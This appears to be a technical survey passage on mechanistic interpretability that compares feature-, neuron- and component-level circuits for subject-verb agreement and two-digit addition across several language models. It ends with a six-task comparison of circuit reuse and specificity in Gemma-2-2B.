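| Detect the noun's number | Embeddings; MLP and residual stream, layers 0–4 | MLP and residual stream, layers 0–22 |
| Detect the start or end of a phrase or clause | Attention, MLP and residual stream, layers 2–3 | Attention, MLP and residual stream, layers 0–23 |
| Track the number of a whole noun phrase | None reported | Mostly residual stream, layers 11–18 |
| Promote a singular or plural verb | Attention and residual stream, layers 4–5 | Attention, MLP and residual stream, layers 16–25 |

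The features affect the verb form by two routes. Features for the noun's number promote the matching verb form directly, while features for phrase and clause boundaries help move that number information to the end of the clause.

The label "boundary detector" is probably incomplete. The word "that" is the same in the singular and plural prompts, so patching a feature that responded only to it would have no effect, and the feature would not be in the circuit. These features' activations must therefore also depend on the subject's number. The link to number is clearer in Gemma's noun-phrase trackers, which stay active on every token from the noun to the end of its phrase and promote the matching verb form at each position.

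In Pythia-70M, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share over 85% of their features. Both have less in common with the circuits for the two types of sentence in which the subject comes last.

### A head that writes the subject's number

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied subject-verb agreement at the component level in English and Spanish. Their main model was Gemma 2B, from the generation before Gemma-2-2B. They ran it on a sentence with the wrong subject number, patched in activations from the matching sentence with the right number, and measured how much the logit difference recovered.

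In the early layers, only the subject noun's position mattered much. In layer 13, attention moved information from that position to the last token. Head 7 in that layer (head 13.7) had the largest effect of any head, followed by head 17.4. Head 17.7 made the correct verb less likely.

MLP blocks 13 to 16 made most of the direct contribution to the answer, especially MLP 13, where neuron 2069 contributed the most. Gemma's neurons can take large negative values as well as positive ones, so this neuron promotes plural verbs like "are" and "were" when it is positive and singular verbs like "is" and "has" when it is negative. The dot product of head 13.7's output with one set of the neuron's input weights was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, so the head supplies the neuron with a signal for the subject's number.

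A single direction in the head's output separated singular subjects from plural ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using English sentences. Adding it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects switched the model's preference to plural verbs, and subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect. The head therefore writes the same signal for grammatical number in both languages.

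Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They patched each attention head to map which heads mattered, then correlated the maps between languages in the same model. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps. The English map resembled theirs more closely in the third person singular, where English verbs do change.

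The similarity was stronger when the metric compared the two competing verb endings than when it used only the correct ending's logit, so the choice of metric again affected how much the circuits seemed to agree. However, the prompts asked the model to conjugate a verb after a pronoun, so these heads may not be the ones that carry grammatical number across a clause.

### Can the head and the features be matched in Gemma-2-2B?

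Ferrando and Costa-jussà repeated their experiments on Gemma-2-2B, the larger of Marks and colleagues' two models. Head 19.3 writes the number signal in this model, again mostly along one direction. Steering with the English direction reversed the model's verb preference in Spanish for plural subjects, but only weakened it for singular ones.

This gives a head and a feature circuit in the same model, and the two are at least compatible. The features that promote verb forms span layers 16 to 25 and include attention features, so some could represent the output of head 19.3. Gemma's attention SAEs take the concatenated outputs of a layer's heads as input, so one could check this by splitting the features by head. Marks and colleagues did not do this.

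The two studies also used different sentences. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used relative clauses in which the subject acts, such as "The executive that embarrassed...", while Marks and colleagues used ones in which someone else acts, such as "The athlete that the managers like". A fair test would use one set of sentences, hold the verb-form features fixed and check whether patching head 19.3 still changes the verb.

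### Eighteen neurons and one head

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) described a much smaller circuit in Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons per layer. Using sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The guard near the doctors", they found a circuit of 18 neurons and one head. The head has the same number as the one in Gemma 2B, 13.7, but this is a coincidence because they are different models.

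The circuit has three stages:

1. **Amplifier neurons.** Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 act at the subject. They are really plural detectors. One in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, but about −0.10 on both singular nouns and words that aren't nouns.
2. **A transporting head.** Head 13.7 moves the number to the last token.
3. **Readout neurons.** Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 act at the last token. Three promote the correct verb form and five work against it. Replacing all five opposing neurons with their averages increased the model's preference for the correct verb by about 25%.

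The neurons in the first group are better described as amplifiers than detectors, because the number signal probably exists before they act. Yao and colleagues left MLP 0 out of the circuit because removing it at the subject damaged the model's predictions too broadly. They suggest that MLP 0 may build the number signal, which the later neurons then strengthen.

They tested the circuit in two ways. Let $G$ be the model's average log-probability difference in favour of the original verb. It is 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their partners, where the subject's number is reversed. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced it to 0.76, which gives a necessity of

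$$\frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\%$$

Replacing them with their values from the partner sentence changed $G$ to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency of

$$\frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 83\%$$

The same tests on head 13.7 alone gave 67% and 68%. Adding 18 neurons raised the scores by only 11 and 15 percentage points because the neurons and the head are mostly on the same route, so their effects overlap. Within the head, one direction out of 256 accounted for almost the entire effect. Replacing the other 255 directions slightly strengthened the preference for the original verb.

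As a control, Yao and colleagues left the circuit alone and replaced all the other neurons in the same blocks and positions with their values from sentences whose subjects had the opposite grammatical number. The preference for the correct verb barely changed, at 3.54. Those blocks contain about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit, so this is strong evidence that the circuit captures most of what the blocks contribute to the task.

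The circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. Sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The readout neurons may therefore be specific to verbs that directly follow a noun phrase.

The circuit is only part of the model's mechanism for agreement. Head 15.2 and neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number. Yao and colleagues chose some of the candidate neurons by hand, and they don't claim that the circuit is the smallest or best.

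### Do the feature circuits show the same stages?

Both kinds of circuit begin with units that respond to the subject's grammatical number and end with units that promote a verb form. But the feature circuits don't establish that the first stage amplifies the number signal, because an SAE feature on the residual stream shows only that the signal is present, whereas a neuron's output shows what an MLP block adds. Testing for amplification in the feature circuits would require measuring how much the MLP features strengthen a signal already in the stream.

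The middle stage is harder to match. Marks and colleagues report that attention moves information about the subject's number to the last token, but they did not break this step down by head, so it isn't clear whether one head moves most of it. Their boundary features also suggest that some of this information passes through other words first.

Yao and colleagues' measurements support this. By the end of training, head 13.7 reads from both the subject and the preposition, and the subject connection has about twice the effect. The circuit looks simpler than the feature account partly because they left the preposition neurons out of the final version. Ferrando and Costa-jussà likewise found subject information at "that" and at the verb after it in Gemma 2B, whose head 13.7 attends broadly instead of focusing on the noun. A head could attend broadly and still recover the subject's number if several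 words already carry it.

The layer where the readout begins depends on the architecture, so it can differ between models even if the algorithm is the same. In Pythia, a head can't feed the MLP block of its own layer, so the readout neurons begin in layer 14. Gemma 2B runs attention before the MLP block, so its head 13.7 can feed a neuron in the same layer.

The evidence that the methods agree is better for how the circuits generalize. Marks and colleagues' feature overlap suggests that one mechanism handles both prepositional phrases and relative clauses, while simple sentences work somewhat differently. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern with interventions in another Pythia model. The circuit they found on prepositional phrases had a sufficiency of 89% and 80% on two kinds of relative clause. Activations from these longer sentences controlled the verb in simple sentences with a sufficiency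 of 85% to 93%, but activations from simple sentences had a sufficiency of only 53% to 59% in the longer ones.

Matching individual nodes between these models makes no sense. Pythia-70M doesn't have a layer 13, and even models with the same architecture differ. In ten training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds, the most important head at the end of training was different every time, and its layer ranged from 16 to 23. These differences in layer are meaningful, although head numbers within a layer are arbitrary.

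The heads that handle agreement can also change within one training run. Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when heads 15.7 and 15.2 were the most important. By step 18,000, head 13.7 was the most important, although performance had hardly changed. Comparisons across these models can therefore match heads only by role, and even comparisons within one model need to use the same training checkpoint.

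### Neurons measured in the wrong place

Marks and colleagues reported that 100 feature nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B explained most of the models' performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 and 50,000 neurons, respectively. A footnote defines a "neuron" as any coordinate of an internal vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes just before it. For an MLP block, they used the coordinates of its output. These counts therefore don't necessarily show that neurons in the stricter sense are a very poor basis for circuits.

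Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the neurons inside the block instead. If $h$ is the list of neuron activations, the block's output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\, h = \sum_k h_k\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the fixed vector that neuron $k$ writes. The elements of $h$ are the MLP activations, and the coordinates of the sum are the MLP outputs. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives training a reason to put meaningful information in individual neurons. Each output coordinate mixes the contributions of all the neurons, and nothing comparable encourages a single coordinate to have a meaning.

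Suppose one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and the 2,048 coordinates of the vector it writes contribute equally to the answer. A circuit built from MLP activations then needs one node to explain the whole effect, while a circuit built from MLP outputs needs 1,024 nodes to explain half of it.

Arora and colleagues found that, on the same four kinds of sentence in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar faithfulness. The factor was also about 100 in Gemma-2-2B. Dividing the size of Marks and colleagues' neuron circuit for Gemma-2-2B, 50,000, by 100 gives 500, the size of their feature circuit for that model. This conversion is only rough, because their neuron circuits also included coordinates of the attention outputs and the residual stream.

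The change of baseline explains most of the gap. With integrated gradients, the ten-point averaging that Marks and colleagues also used, neuron circuits in Llama were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues then ranked the neurons with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and replacing those neurons with averages removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. RelP helped the SAEs trained on MLP outputs only slightly, so the neuron circuits were now about as small as the SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues tested every circuit in the original model, so RelP's simplified backward pass affected which neurons they chose but not how the circuits ran.

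The neurons also kept their advantage over MLP outputs without paired prompts. Arora and colleagues ranked them against a baseline of zero instead of a partner prompt, which is closer to how an attribution graph counts contributions.

### What equal size leaves open

Counting nodes favours features in one respect, because in both studies an SAE's error term can count as a single node even though it is a whole vector and can carry a lot of information. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such nodes aren't comparable with neurons. When they removed the residual-stream error nodes, the circuits' performance dropped severely. Neuron circuits need no error nodes because the neurons reproduce the block's output exactly.

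The 200 neurons are an incomplete circuit, however. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits have no nodes for attention, so the heads keep running and can carry the subject's grammatical number to the last token without adding to the neuron count. Yao and colleagues' circuit includes the head that carries this information, but its tests cover only certain layers and positions. The difference between 18 and 200 neurons is therefore weak evidence about which model has the simpler mechanism.

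The neurons in Llama show a similar division of roles. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, the important neurons at the subject and the preposition are mostly in the middle layers, and many encode the noun's number. At the last token, the important neurons are mostly in late layers and relate to the verb's number. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. The preposition also appears in both Pythia accounts.

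Features might still be easier to interpret. People rated features from Marks and colleagues' agreement circuit at 62 out of 100 for interpretability, and neurons at 30. But that comparison used the same loose definition of a neuron, so it doesn't show how people would rate the neurons inside MLP blocks. Some of Arora and colleagues' automatic descriptions fit the task well, but others, such as one about production processes in the chemical industry, seem unrelated to grammar.

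Even a circuit with few nodes can have too many edges for anyone to follow, whether the nodes are neurons or features. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

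## Two-digit addition

To complete "36+59=", a language model has to combine two numbers that it reads at different tokens. Studies of this task largely agree that attention heads bring both numbers to the last token, where MLP blocks turn them into an answer. But the studies variously describe the calculation as a large collection of rules of thumb, a rotation of circles, and a lookup table for pairs of digits. Addition is therefore a good test of whether two circuits can share locations and still use different algorithms.

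### Neurons as rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a component-level circuit for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. Their prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers up to 1,000. To measure each component's effect on the answer, they replaced its activation with the one from a prompt with a different answer. Most of the MLP blocks were important, but only a few attention heads were, and each of those heads copied information from one number or operator to the last token. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four operations.

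A linear classifier could recover the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards. In the MLP blocks from that layer on, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each of these neurons' activations for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed a simple pattern. One neuron is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule of this kind. For 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, and no single rule gives the answer.

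Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where the rule applies. Accuracy on other prompts fell less, so the rules have the effects their names suggest. However, people chose the categories, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, so the same neurons might also fit a more orderly description.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model represents numbers. Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They fitted the residual stream at a number $a$ with a linear combination of these nine terms:

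$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each period $T$ gives a circle. On the period-10 circle, numbers with the same last digit share a position, and on the period-2 circle, all even numbers do. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the one the helix predicts for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

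They propose that GPT-J adds by rotating these circles, using the Clock algorithm that earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into logits. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than a 27-dimensional summary did.

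Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation itself. They suspect that the MLP blocks use identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

but their evidence mainly concerns the helices before this step and the helix after it. The helix for the sum also fitted less well in Llama 3.1 8B, which they think may use additional methods.

### A lookup table in Claude 3.5 Haiku

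Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made an attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million features. The graph has two main routes to the answer:

- **Rough size.** A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for a number near 36 plus a number near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92.
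- **Last digit.** A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 leads to one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

The two routes combine to give 95. The middle feature in each route is a lookup feature, which links a particular combination of inputs to a property of the sum.

The last-digit lookup feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, it is active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature with features for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998, which ends in 8 like 9 + 9 = 18.

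Tests on 36 + 59 itself gave less consistent results. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if Haiku had added 9 and 9 as the last digits. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 changed the answer to 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would have given an answer ending in 2.

Haiku's own explanation was no help. Asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

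The three studies differ in their models, prompts and metrics:

| Study | Main model | Prompts | How it scores a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Four operations, numbers up to 1,000 | Change in the probabilities of two answers when patched |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99, after an instruction to output only a number | Change in the correct answer's logit when patched |
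| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One sum for the graph, 10,000 for describing features | Linear contribution, with attention frozen |

The first two studies also report results for each other's models or close relatives, so the neuron rules and the helix overlap more than the table shows. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't look for a helix in it.

### Adding 36 and 59 both ways

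On the helix, adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of five |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The period-100 circle gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 10° would shift the result by almost three. On the period-10 circle, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the same error would not change the digit. A noisy helix would therefore give the answer's approximate size and a reliable last digit, much like the two routes in Haiku's graph. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern: when it answers with a wrong number, that number is off by exactly 10 in over 70% of cases.

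A lookup feature could even be part of the rotation. Suppose the residual stream at the last token holds the period-10 circles of both numbers, $a$ and $b$, and a feature computes

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(a-6)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi(b-9)}{10} - 1.9\right)$$

The two cosines add up to 2 if $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9, and to at most 1.81 for any other pair of last digits, so the feature is active only for that pair. If it writes the direction for 5 on the sum's circle, it is a lookup feature like Haiku's. A hundred such features, one for each pair of last digits, would carry out the whole period-10 rotation.

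This construction is hypothetical, not a finding about either model. But it shows that the lookup and helix accounts can both be right, since one can describe the step that the other leaves unexplained.

The rules of thumb can be consistent with the helix in a similar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Replacing the real inputs with these modelled ones kept about 75% of the performance. If a neuron's input is a period-10 wave that peaks when the sum ends in 5, and the nonlinearity removes the low values, the neuron is active only for sums that end in 5 or a nearby digit. With a period-100 wave, it is active for a range of sums. Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons by their activations after the nonlinearity, so they could see a rule where Kantamneni and Tegmark, who fitted the inputs, saw a wave.

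### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

The accounts differ on what should happen when part of the model is removed. Removing a lookup feature for 6 and 9 should affect only sums of numbers ending in those digits. If the model instead spreads each rotation over a few neurons that respond to many sums, removing one of those neurons should disturb many answers slightly.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make this testable. They first located a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the sum at the last token, just after layer 18. They selected the neurons in that layer's MLP block that write most strongly into this subspace, and 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, passed their threshold. Setting these to zero lowered addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the block to zero lowered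 it only to 86%.

Each of the 28 responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes onto a circle with the same period. Llama also uses these 28 for questions such as "what month is six months after August?", where it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

Two of the neurons respond to parity. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Together they are close to a small lookup table. When Feucht and colleagues removed both neurons, probability on the month questions shifted to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, so the damage was spread over many questions.

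A period-5 neuron shows how Llama can combine two numbers. Llama's MLP neurons are gated, so each multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On questions about the time of day, one of this neuron's readings responds to hours that are multiples of five, and the other to waits of one, six or eleven hours. The product is large only when both conditions hold, so the neuron acts as a lookup entry for one pair of remainders after division by five. Together, the outputs of the period-5 neurons point towards the sum on the circle. On plain addition prompts, both readings respond to both numbers, so the entries are less clear.

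In Llama, the same neurons look like entries in a lookup table when examined individually and like a rotation when examined together. The circles may not be the model's only record of the sum, because Feucht and colleagues had to make them ten times larger than normal when they steered the answer by changing positions on them.

### Shattered geometry

The sparsity penalty, which may explain the features for single start years in the greater-than task, could also cause a dictionary to obscure a circular representation of last digits. The penalty favors ten separate digit features, only one of which is active at a time, over a position on a circle, which usually takes two active coordinates.

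Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues raised this objection to their own method in their joint post of August 2025. They noted that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. For addition, their example, attribution graphs show lookup features instead of the helix. A transcoder can therefore give the right output on every prompt and still misrepresent how the model organises numbers.

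They added that a graph for one prompt is an "execution trace". It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes $x + y$ for any two numbers. Discoveries like the helix come from studying many related prompts. The plots of Haiku's features over 10,000 sums partly address this limitation, but the edges in the graph still come from one sum.

Shattering does not necessarily destroy the geometry completely. The decoder vectors of the ten digit features could still lie on a circle, which someone could recover from the weights. Whether they do depends on what the transcoder has learned, which in many cases seems to be copies of the model's neurons.

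### Transcoder features that are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 open-source transcoders with the neurons that they replace. In a gated MLP block, neuron $i$ has the activation

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are its two readings of the residual stream, with weight vectors $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. At large positive activations, the neuron responds mainly to the direction $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and at large negative ones to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. They therefore treated each neuron as two units, one per sign.

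A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. The threshold was 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

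The table uses the 0.6 threshold. The second and third columns describe a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The last two show the share of neuron features among the 25 most influential features per token in attribution graphs:

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activations | Graphs, first third of layers | Graphs, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 16% | 45% |
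| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 15% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 15% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 27% | 46% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B (CLT) | 28.7% | 49.3% | 11% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (CLT) | 13.0% | 38.0% | 11% | 38% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they activate more than ten times as often as other features on average, so they make up a large share of the active features. They are much less common in early layers.

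The neuron features also account for most of the match between a transcoder and the local behaviour of the MLP block it replaces. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP block, which show how each output responds to a small change in each input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. It was about the same with the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 with only the remaining features.

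The replacement score measures how much of the influence on a graph's output comes from the input tokens through its features rather than from error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the most active neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features per token did not. Neurons with a trained linear correction, however, had already given predictions closer to the original model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves their reconstruction of the MLP output without affecting the model's behaviour.

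Transcoders also represent some concepts that single neurons don't. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the selected transcoder feature in Gemma 3 4B was most active on the right pair 75.6% of the time, while the selected neurons almost never were. This is a reason to keep looking at the features that match no neuron, although it doesn't prove that the model uses them.

### The addition neurons inside a transcoder

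Shabalin and Piotrowski then returned to layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, using the 28 neurons as a known answer. They selected features from three transcoders for that layer by the same rule that Feucht and colleagues had used for neurons. This gave between 48 and 87 features per transcoder. Most were neuron features for the addition neurons, and they covered the same periods.

Removing the contributions of these neuron features lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing the neurons themselves caused a similar drop, from 94.6% to 23.6%. The selected features that matched neurons less well had no strong causal effects, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of training.

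This is the closest agreement between features and model components in any of the addition studies. The comparison uses the same model and task at both levels, and nearly the same test. It also weakens the geometry objection for this layer, since the features' decoder vectors lie on the same circles as the neurons'. The transcoder kept this geometry by copying the neurons that produce it.

### Features with an exact address

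A neuron feature can be located much more precisely than most features because it corresponds to a specific neuron in a specific MLP block. Researchers can remove that neuron from the original model and check the effect without relying on a dictionary, and they can use its weights to find which heads feed it. They also don't have to guess which block the feature belongs to when comparing it with a component-level circuit.

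A feature can identify a specific neuron without matching it exactly. At a cosine similarity of 0.6, 36% of a vector's squared length lies along the neuron's direction, and at 0.9 the share is 81%. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, features that matched a neuron were typically active about a third as often as that neuron, so removing the neuron can affect text on which the feature is inactive. Some features also combine several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had other roles, and the transcoder's clearer "red" features mixed two to four neurons.

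Haiku's lookup features may be harder to match to neurons because they come from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In the two open CLTs that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the features that wrote most to later layers matched neurons least. The feature for adding 6 and 9 may therefore not correspond to any single neuron, even if Haiku's neurons carry out the same calculation.

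## Six tasks compared at three levels in Gemma-2-2B

The addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B closely matched transcoder features, but only in one layer and for one task. Most other comparisons so far combine studies that used different prompts or metrics. Li and Subramani avoided this problem by running one discovery method on the same model and prompts with three kinds of node: components, MLP neurons and SAE features. Their results show how the choice of node affects a circuit's stability and how closely it is tied to one task. The study did not match the features to the components, so whether the three circuits contain the same computation remains open.

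### One procedure, three kinds of node

The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic (such as "true and (false or true)"), IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard sets of science exam questions from the ARC benchmark. Li and Subramani tested components and neurons in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They tested features only in Gemma-2-2B, because training SAEs for the other four would have taken too many resources.

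The procedure has three steps:

1. Take 1,000 prompts for a task and pair each with a corrupted prompt that has the same format but a different answer. For addition this is another sum, and for multiple choice it is the same question with the options in a different order.
2. For each prompt, use EAP-IG to estimate every node's effect on the log-probability of the correct answer. The top K% of nodes form the circuit for that prompt.
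3. Keep the nodes that appear in at least P% of the 1,000 circuits. These form the consensus circuit for the task.

The main results use K = 10% and P = 50%. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$, $S$ is the consensus circuit and $n$ is the number of prompts, then

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

A reuse of 90% means that, on average, 90% of the nodes in one prompt's circuit also appear in the circuits of at least half the prompts.

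Necessity, as defined earlier, compares removing the circuit with removing a matched random set. Here, removing a node means setting it to zero. If a model scores 80% when intact, 76% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is (76 − 20)/80 = 0.70.

A circuit can be necessary for a task just because the model needs it for everything. To check this, Li and Subramani also removed the circuits of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A(B)$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

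$$\Delta_A(A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A(B)$$

A gap near zero means that the task's own circuit matters no more to it than the other circuits do. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, with the gap as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy:

| | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the whole model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Nodes kept for each prompt | About 24 | About 24,000 | About 1,100 to 3,100 |
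| Nodes in a consensus circuit | 22 to 25 | 2,242 on average | 226 on average |
| Reuse | 91–100% | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Average specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

The 10% cut-off works differently for features. Only features whose activation differs between the original and corrupted prompts get a score, about 10,700 to 31,100 per prompt. The circuit is the top 10% of these, not of the whole dictionary.

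### Stable components and changing features

Much of the high component reuse in Gemma could arise by chance, because EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks so highly in this model that they fill almost the whole circuit for every task. Suppose each prompt's circuit contained two heads and 22 of the 26 MLP blocks, all chosen at random. Each block would then appear in about 85% of the circuits and pass the 50% threshold. Reuse would be at least 22/24, or about 92%, even though the selection didn't depend on the task.

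The evidence that component circuits are stable is better in other models. At K = 30%, attention heads made up 86–90% of the consensus circuits in the Llama and Qwen models, yet reuse was at least 50% for every model and task. If heads were chosen at random, each would appear in about 30% of the circuits and almost never be included in the consensus circuit.

Feature circuits change much more from prompt to prompt. Feature reuse was 41% for addition, 29% for the colour questions and 22% for IOI, but only 2–5% for Boolean logic and the science questions. Features and neurons differ much only on addition, where neuron reuse was 4%. Without addition, average reuse would be about 12.6% for features and 10.5% for neurons. The study does not identify the shared addition features, so it is unclear whether they resemble the lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

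Low reuse could result from an SAE splitting one general feature into many narrow ones, a problem that tends to get worse as dictionaries grow. Li and Subramani checked this with SAEs four times as wide on the three tasks with the highest reuse. Reuse stayed the same on two of them and fell slightly on addition, so dictionary size is unlikely to be the main cause.

These results matter for attribution graphs because each graph describes one prompt. If fewer than one in 20 of a prompt's features recur in half of the other prompts, a feature circuit for that prompt is a poor guide to the whole task. The evidence is indirect, since attribution graphs use transcoders and have no corrupted prompt, but the narrow greater-than features in GPT-2 small pose a similar problem.

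### Which circuits belong to one task

Removing the feature circuit for addition eliminated all of Gemma's accuracy on addition. For the colour questions and the two sets of science questions, removing a task's own feature circuit eliminated 55–72% of the accuracy. Removing another task's circuit eliminated only 26–31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. Neuron circuits gave very similar results, with specificity gaps within eight percentage points of those for feature circuits on every task.

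Boolean logic and IOI showed no gap at any level, which lowers the average feature gap; over the other four tasks, it is about 42%. Boolean logic could hardly have shown a gap, because the intact model was right only 51% of the time on a task with two possible answers.

The component circuits had no specificity on average, but in Gemma this follows almost directly from which components they contain. The consensus circuits include between 19 and 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, and any two have a Jaccard index of at least 0.62. Removing that many MLP blocks is likely to damage performance on any task, not just the one whose prompts were used to select them.

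The circuits' size also undermines the random control. The addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so there aren't enough blocks left to form a random set of the same size and type. The necessity scores of Gemma's component circuits therefore lack a fair comparison. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it compares circuits with one another.

Smaller component circuits were sometimes specific. At K = 1%, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most of the models, and in Gemma-2-2B it contained only two MLP blocks. The circuits at K = 10% therefore lack specificity partly because they include so much of the model.

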